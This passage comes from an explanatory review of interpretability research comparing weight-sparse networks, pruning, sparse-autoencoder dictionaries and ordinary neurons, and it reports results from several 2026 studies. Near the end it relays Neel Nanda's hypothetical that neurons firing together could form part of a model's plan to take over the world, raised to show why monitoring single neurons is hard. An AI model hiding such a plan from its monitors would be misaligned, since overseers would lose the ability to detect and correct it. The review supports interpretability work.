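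They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards the pair for predicting text well when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

The team then changed one channel in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, from "return True" towards "while True", raised the probability of a colon less steeply. Both examples were hand-picked. A bridge maps a sparse channel to a direction in the dense model's residual stream, so it doesn't make the dense model's own neurons easier to interpret.

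### Whether pruning finds the real computation

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of connections, so the sparse models' advantage isn't just a result of counting connections.

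However, the pruned circuits didn't always work like the full model. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model was never trained to do.

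Pruning also changed what some nodes meant. In a pruned circuit, one node was negative on questions and roughly zero elsewhere, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. A label based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for the full model.

In another task, the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases.

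Normalisation layers explain part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right answer in a vector of length 20, and normalisation divides by the length, giving 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of those nodes and the vector's length falls to 2, the result is still 0.5, so one node appears to have the same effect as ten. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

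Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. His results therefore don't show that the quote or bracket circuits are wrong, but they are a good reason to doubt a small circuit that nobody has checked against the full model.

### Removing connections after training

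Deleting the smallest weights from a trained dense network would take much less compute, but studies of image networks suggest that this doesn't make neurons more interpretable.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, repeatedly pruned ResNet-50, reset the remaining weights to values from early in training and trained them again. They used Network Dissection to count concept detectors among 2,048 units. The count stayed about the same until between 17% and 10% of the weights remained, when accuracy also began to fall. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet and found a correlation of only 0.092 between the share of weights removed and Zimmermann and colleagues' automated interpretability score. Some of their networks scored well even though they classified images almost at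 random.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, compared neurons and circuits in pruned and dense vision transformers, including a dense model that received the same extra training as the pruned ones. For each image class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in the last block and measured how well each one separated that class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

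| Model | Separation by neurons | Circuit size, share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 0.853 | 15.0% |
| Dense model with extra training | 0.773 | about 15.2% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.791 | 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.774 | 15.8% |

The neurons became less specific to a class, but the extra training without pruning also had this effect. The pruned circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense ones but slightly more nodes, so for these models the circuits were simpler only in their number of weights.

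This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were trained with sparse connections and had far fewer overall. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights after the computation has formed. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

### Evidence about single neurons

Most of Gao and colleagues' evidence is about how nodes are connected. In a small circuit, a few nodes are enough for one task, but the same nodes may do other things on other text. When the team checked some nodes on the whole training distribution, some but not all of them were monosemantic. Their clearest example is a node whose value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose it by hand, and it is an output of an attention head,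 not an MLP neuron. They also show a few randomly chosen nodes, which they call "somewhat interpretable", but these are residual channels.

Two other results suggest that sparse wiring doesn't fully separate meanings. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other uses, though much less than in dense models. The team also replaced each node's activation with one of two values, to test whether its exact value mattered or only whether the node was on or off. This worked better in models with more non-zero weights, so smaller circuits don't necessarily have simpler nodes.

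Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether people could understand single weights across all text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it doesn't. The score is

min(*R*, 1 − *I*)

where *R* is the share of the damage repaired in the first case and *I* the share repaired in the second. For one weight, the rule was "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring it on those tokens repaired all of the damage and restoring it elsewhere repaired none, so the score is 1. A weight passes at 0.75.

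| Model | Pass on one new sample of text | Pass reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, about 99% zeros | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, about 98% zeros | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages count only non-zero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The dense model has about 50 times as many non-zero weights, so the 1.5% that people can describe is still about eight times as many weights as the sparse model's 9.6%. Sparse training therefore didn't produce more weights that people can describe, but it left far fewer that they can't, which helps someone tracing a neuron's inputs. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the order of the models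 stayed the same.

Weights can reveal details that a neuron's activations hide. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its strongest input weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed". "Verbs of speech" describes this neuron fairly well, but the weights also show how the network excludes similar verbs.

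A neuron can also be easier to describe than its input weights. Neuron 863 fires on double quotes, but one of its input weights scored 0.99 and another 0. The rules are mostly tests for particular tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role would fail even if that were its only role.

None of these studies scores a random sample of MLP neurons in a weight-sparse model against neurons from a dense model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues have released the weights of their sparse models, so other researchers could score those neurons by detection, using examples from the full model and from the whole range of activation.

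## Choosing between a redesigned network, ordinary neurons and a learned dictionary

Most of the redesigns described so far require training a new network. Someone who has to understand an existing model can instead interpret its neurons directly, or train a dictionary on its activations and interpret the dictionary's entries. Since 2023, much of the work on interpreting language models has relied on dictionaries, because researchers believed that ordinary neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, at least for some purposes.

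### What a dictionary can separate

A dictionary entry is a direction in a layer's activations, so it can represent a feature that no single neuron represents. Suppose a layer has three channels, and pictures of cats activate them as (2, 1, 0) and pictures of cars as (2, 0, 1). The first channel is the most active, but it responds equally to both. If the dictionary has these two vectors as its entries, a picture of a cat is one unit of the cat entry and none of the car entry. A picture with both gives (4, 1, 1), which is one unit of each.

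In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one team member rated 162 neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which were which, and found the entries substantially more interpretable. The rater saw examples from each unit's whole range of activation, which makes this better evidence than ratings based only on the examples that activated each unit most strongly. The evidence is still limited, because only one person did the rating and the model was very small.

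Colin and colleagues collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments on image networks. They took 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, and derived a dictionary-based counterpart for each. Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary entries, and did nine practice trials followed by 40 trials of the forced-choice task described earlier.

People did better with dictionary entries in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. If each experiment used 80 units of each kind, there were about 35 responses per unit, which is enough to compare averages but not to rank individual units. The strongly activating reference images came from the 150 images, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most, so the result covers only the top 0.3% of activations.

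Colin and colleagues built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because an SAE can learn directions that ReLU activations never take. The factorisation approximates a table of activations *A* as *ZDᵀ*, where *D* holds the dictionary entries, *Z* holds the amount of each entry in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. The study's result is therefore good evidence that neurons aren't the most readable directions in these networks, but weaker evidence that SAEs find more readable ones.

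### What a dictionary misses

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations *a* only approximately:

*a* = Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢ* + *ε*

Here *dᵢ* is a dictionary entry, *fᵢ* is its activation and *ε* is the reconstruction error. The network uses all of *a*, including *ε*. If part of a computation depends on *ε*, tracing it leads to a vector that the dictionary can't describe.

The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary might have a single entry for music, while a larger one has separate entries for opera, jazz and song lyrics. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, training a larger dictionary is not enough to determine the "right" list of features.

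Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "begins with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "snake" has the direction (0, 1), so the token "snake" has the vector (1, 1). Rebuilding this vector from both entries takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "snake" entry instead points along (1, 1)/√2, that entry alone can rebuild the vector with an activation of about 1.41. Training penalises large or numerous activations, so it favours the combined entry. The "begins with S" entry then does not activate on "snake", and its description does not mention this exception.

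Arora, Wu and colleagues list these faults among their reasons for returning to neurons. They add that a dictionary is hard to use throughout a model's training, because tracking the changing activations takes extra computation. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are the values the network computes with.

### Small circuits from ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 to test them.

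They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top *k* and set all the others to their average activations. If *m* is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing kept))

If the preference for the right form is 4 points in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit alone and 0 with nothing kept, faithfulness is 0.95. The team also removed the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should then disappear.

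The first change of method was to treat the MLP layer's hidden activations as its neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's outputs, which have no privileged basis. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed much of the dictionaries' advantage.

Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves the neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the real one, and averages the gradient along the way. This is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. They replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats some parts of the network as constants when calculating gradients, including the attention weights, the divisor in normalisation and the sigmoid inside Swish. Where two signals multiply, it gives each signal half of the gradient.

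The gated neuron from an earlier section shows why the halving helps. With a gate of 3 and an input of 2, its activation is about 5.7. Multiplying each signal by its ordinary gradient assigns about 6.5 to the gate and 5.7 to the input, a total of 12.2, which is more than twice the activation. RelP assigns half the activation, about 2.9, to each, so the total is correct. These approximations affect only which neurons the method picks, because the team tested every circuit in the unmodified model.

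With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token. The SAEs weren't at an obvious disadvantage, since their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra node. The neuron result held when the team chose neurons without using contrasting sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported it.

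But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

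They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, mostly in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

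Rescaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed an answer in GPT-2 XL, though they used a different model and a different kind of intervention.

### Groups that recur across prompts

Arora and colleagues chose the task first and then looked for neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did the opposite with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran ten million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token, using the score

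|*h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h*|

where *h* is a neuron's activation and *p* is the probability of the model's preferred next token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and an algorithm divided the resulting graph into groups.

They then tested each group on new prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after. For a group to pass, removing it had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, and removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers had to do the same. Keeping only the group in those layers had to leave the divergence at 0.2 or less. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, lowering the first to about 62% gives a divergence of 0.2, and lowering it to about 33% gives 0.7. A group can therefore pass even if it preserves the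 prediction only roughly.

The clearest example is a group of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, that promotes words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential" with the group and "crucial" without it. The table shows the results for 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". The four "always on" neurons matter for a large share of all prompts, so the team kept them in the layer tests.

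| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Only the six in the group | 4.99 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are enough to preserve most predictions after "an". Removing only the six neurons harms these predictions more than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons then push the model towards other words.

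The six neurons are partly redundant. In a smaller test with only the group and the always-on neurons active, the divergence was 0.06. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when the team removed any one of the six, including the neuron in layer 14 that produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left. Removing that neuron and the one in layer 5 raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. Ablating the neurons one at a time would have made all six seem unimportant. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

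For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that accounts for at least one layer's contribution. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. In a smaller run, groups with shuffled members covered about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real groups, so some of the coverage would arise by chance.

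Most of the groups do fairly simple things. A language model classified 42% of them as completing common phrases, about 20% as suppressing a particular token, and only 4% as dealing with retrieval and computation. The true figure could be higher than 10.3%, because the method looks only at the last token and can miss groups that are rare in the data. But the current figure does mean that nobody can yet explain most of this model's predictions by listing small groups of neurons.

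### Whether most neurons already have one meaning

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and a co-author of *Zoom In*, makes a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one sign of a neuron's activation, so he counts positive and negative responses separately, as gated neurons require. He reports similar results for mixtures of experts and dense models. If that holds up, routing makes less difference to how interpretable neurons are than the probing studies suggest.

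He argues that researchers mistook generalisation for superposition. A neuron first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron, for example, detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, although it had generalised from one to the other in small steps.

According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata also reinterprets the InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of pointed shapes, because it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This description is better than "cats and cars" because it covers new cases. It fits cat faces and car fronts more obviously than cat legs, which Olah and colleagues also listed among the things that activate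 the neuron.

For GPT-2 XL, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. His 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. But the tools and the standard for success have both changed since then, and thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he finds the work interesting but says several of the examples still look polysemantic. The disagreement is partly about words, since Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as having one grouped meaning. But it also matters in practice, because someone given only the description "iy" wouldn't expect the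 neuron to fire on "do it yourself". A complete description has to include the offshoots.

People who look hard for a unifying idea may find one that isn't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most random directions. The audit would be much more convincing if the same auditors also described random rotations of the neurons and found far fewer with one main function. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

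Liu and colleagues took the opposite view in January 2026, calling polysemanticity widespread in language models. They counted several concepts per neuron in models including Qwen3-4B, a smaller member of the family that Cammarata audited. Both could be right if most of those concepts are related, or if larger models have narrower neurons, as Cammarata believes. Running both methods on the same neurons would show how much of the disagreement comes from how concepts are counted.

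Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, give further evidence in *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026). According to Shilov and colleagues' summary, Tigges's team found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, and wrote short descriptions that predict the neurons' strong activations. This doesn't establish whether the neurons' weak activations are interpretable too, which is where the SoLU results became doubtful. Several of Shilov's co-authors also work at Goodfire, so these three pieces of work aren't independent.

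### Why training might specialise neurons

A theory from August 2026 gives one reason to expect some monosemantic neurons in an ordinary network. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on data that fall into 25 separate clusters. The right answer depends on a different input coordinate in each cluster, so the network has to identify an input's cluster and then apply that cluster's rule, though the training data don't label the clusters.

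A single neuron can do both jobs. Let *r* be a coordinate that is about 1 inside a cluster and about 0 outside it, and let *v* be the coordinate that determines the answer inside the cluster. A neuron that computes ReLU(5*r* + *v* − 4) gives roughly ReLU(1 + *v*) inside the cluster and ReLU(*v* − 4) outside it. Since *v* is rarely above 4, the neuron responds to *v* almost only inside the cluster.

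Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its weights scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for alignment with one cluster's two coordinates. They measured how much of each specialised neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. The last column below uses their averages to estimate the share of active neurons that were specialised and got more than half of their squared activation from one cluster.

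| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons mainly active on one cluster | Share of all active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

The gated networks have the highest percentages of specialised neurons, but the ReLU network has the largest number, about 400 compared with about 170 for ReGLU. The ranking of these activation functions therefore depends on whether a study reports percentages or counts. With random weight directions, almost no neurons met the test for specialisation.

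Specialisation also lets a network learn from less data. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of training examples a network needs grows only polynomially with the number of clusters. The number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial for methods that look for one small set of directions shared by all the data.

The experiment's conditions strongly favour monosemantic neurons. It has far more neurons than clusters, the clusters never occur together, and training uses squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, which can favour sharing neurons between features. The theory explains how neurons can specialise without a redesigned architecture, but because of these conditions we can't use it to predict what fraction of a language model's neurons will do so.

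### Few neurons are not the same as one meaning each

People often confuse the claim that a few neurons are enough for a behaviour with the claim that each of those neurons has one meaning. Suppose one neuron fires after "an" and in chemical formulas, and another fires after "an" and in French text. On English prompts ending in "an", those two neurons might be enough to preserve every prediction, although both are polysemantic. If instead a thousand neurons each detected only "an" and had a tiny effect, all of them would be monosemantic, but there would be no small circuit.

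Arora and colleagues' main result supports only the claim about small circuits. All their test sentences were about agreement, so the tests didn't show what else the 200 neurons do. In the Dallas circuit, the group that promotes "Austin" includes a neuron whose own description is "words ending in 'un'", and the "Dallas" group includes one that responds mainly to Houston. A group's name describes what its neurons do together on one prompt, which may differ from what each neuron responds to on other prompts.

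Shilov and colleagues come closer to testing specificity. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" group passed their tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an", which is strong evidence that the *group* has one function. But their algorithm places every neuron in only one group at each setting, and they acknowledge that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

A small circuit may be enough to explain how a model reached one particular answer, because only the neurons' roles on that prompt matter. Someone who wants to delete a neuron, or monitor it as a warning sign, needs to know everything else it responds to. They can check by sampling its activations over varied text, including weak and strong, positive and negative ones. Even then, Nanda worries about what neurons might do in combination. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part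 of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

### Which option to choose

For a model that already exists, the neurons are a sensible place to start because they take the least work to use and are part of the model itself. If a behaviour depends on too many neurons, or their descriptions fail on weaker activations, a dictionary may separate features that the neurons mix. Anyone who trains a dictionary should still repeat the analysis on the neurons as a baseline, as Arora and colleagues recommend, to see whether the dictionary helped.

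A redesign is worth considering if the model hasn't been trained yet and can be small. The strongest evidence for a redesign is still Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model, whose neurons scored far higher for interpretability than a dense model's at the same loss. The dense model used plain ReLU neurons, so the advantage over a recent gated model might be smaller. For a large general-purpose model, the evidence doesn't yet justify choosing an unusual architecture only to get readable neurons.

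| Option | What it costs | What it covers | What it leaves unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons | No new training, but work to describe neurons and trace circuits | Any model whose activations are available, with no reconstruction error | Features spread over many neurons, and the other uses of neurons in a circuit |
| Learned dictionary | Training and storing a dictionary for each layer, and again if the model changes | Features that don't line up with single neurons | The reconstruction error, and exceptions hidden by absorption |
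| Network with few active neurons | A new model, with eight times as many neurons for the same loss in the one direct test | Most neurons in a small model of simple stories | Neurons with a second meaning, and anything that needs a larger model or more varied text |
| Network with few connections | A new model that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation | Small circuits for simple tasks, down to single weights | Most of the individual weights, and the abilities of large models |
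| Mixture of experts | Little or nothing if the model would use experts anyway | Possibly more neurons that detect one concept | The typical neuron, since the main studies compare only the best experts |
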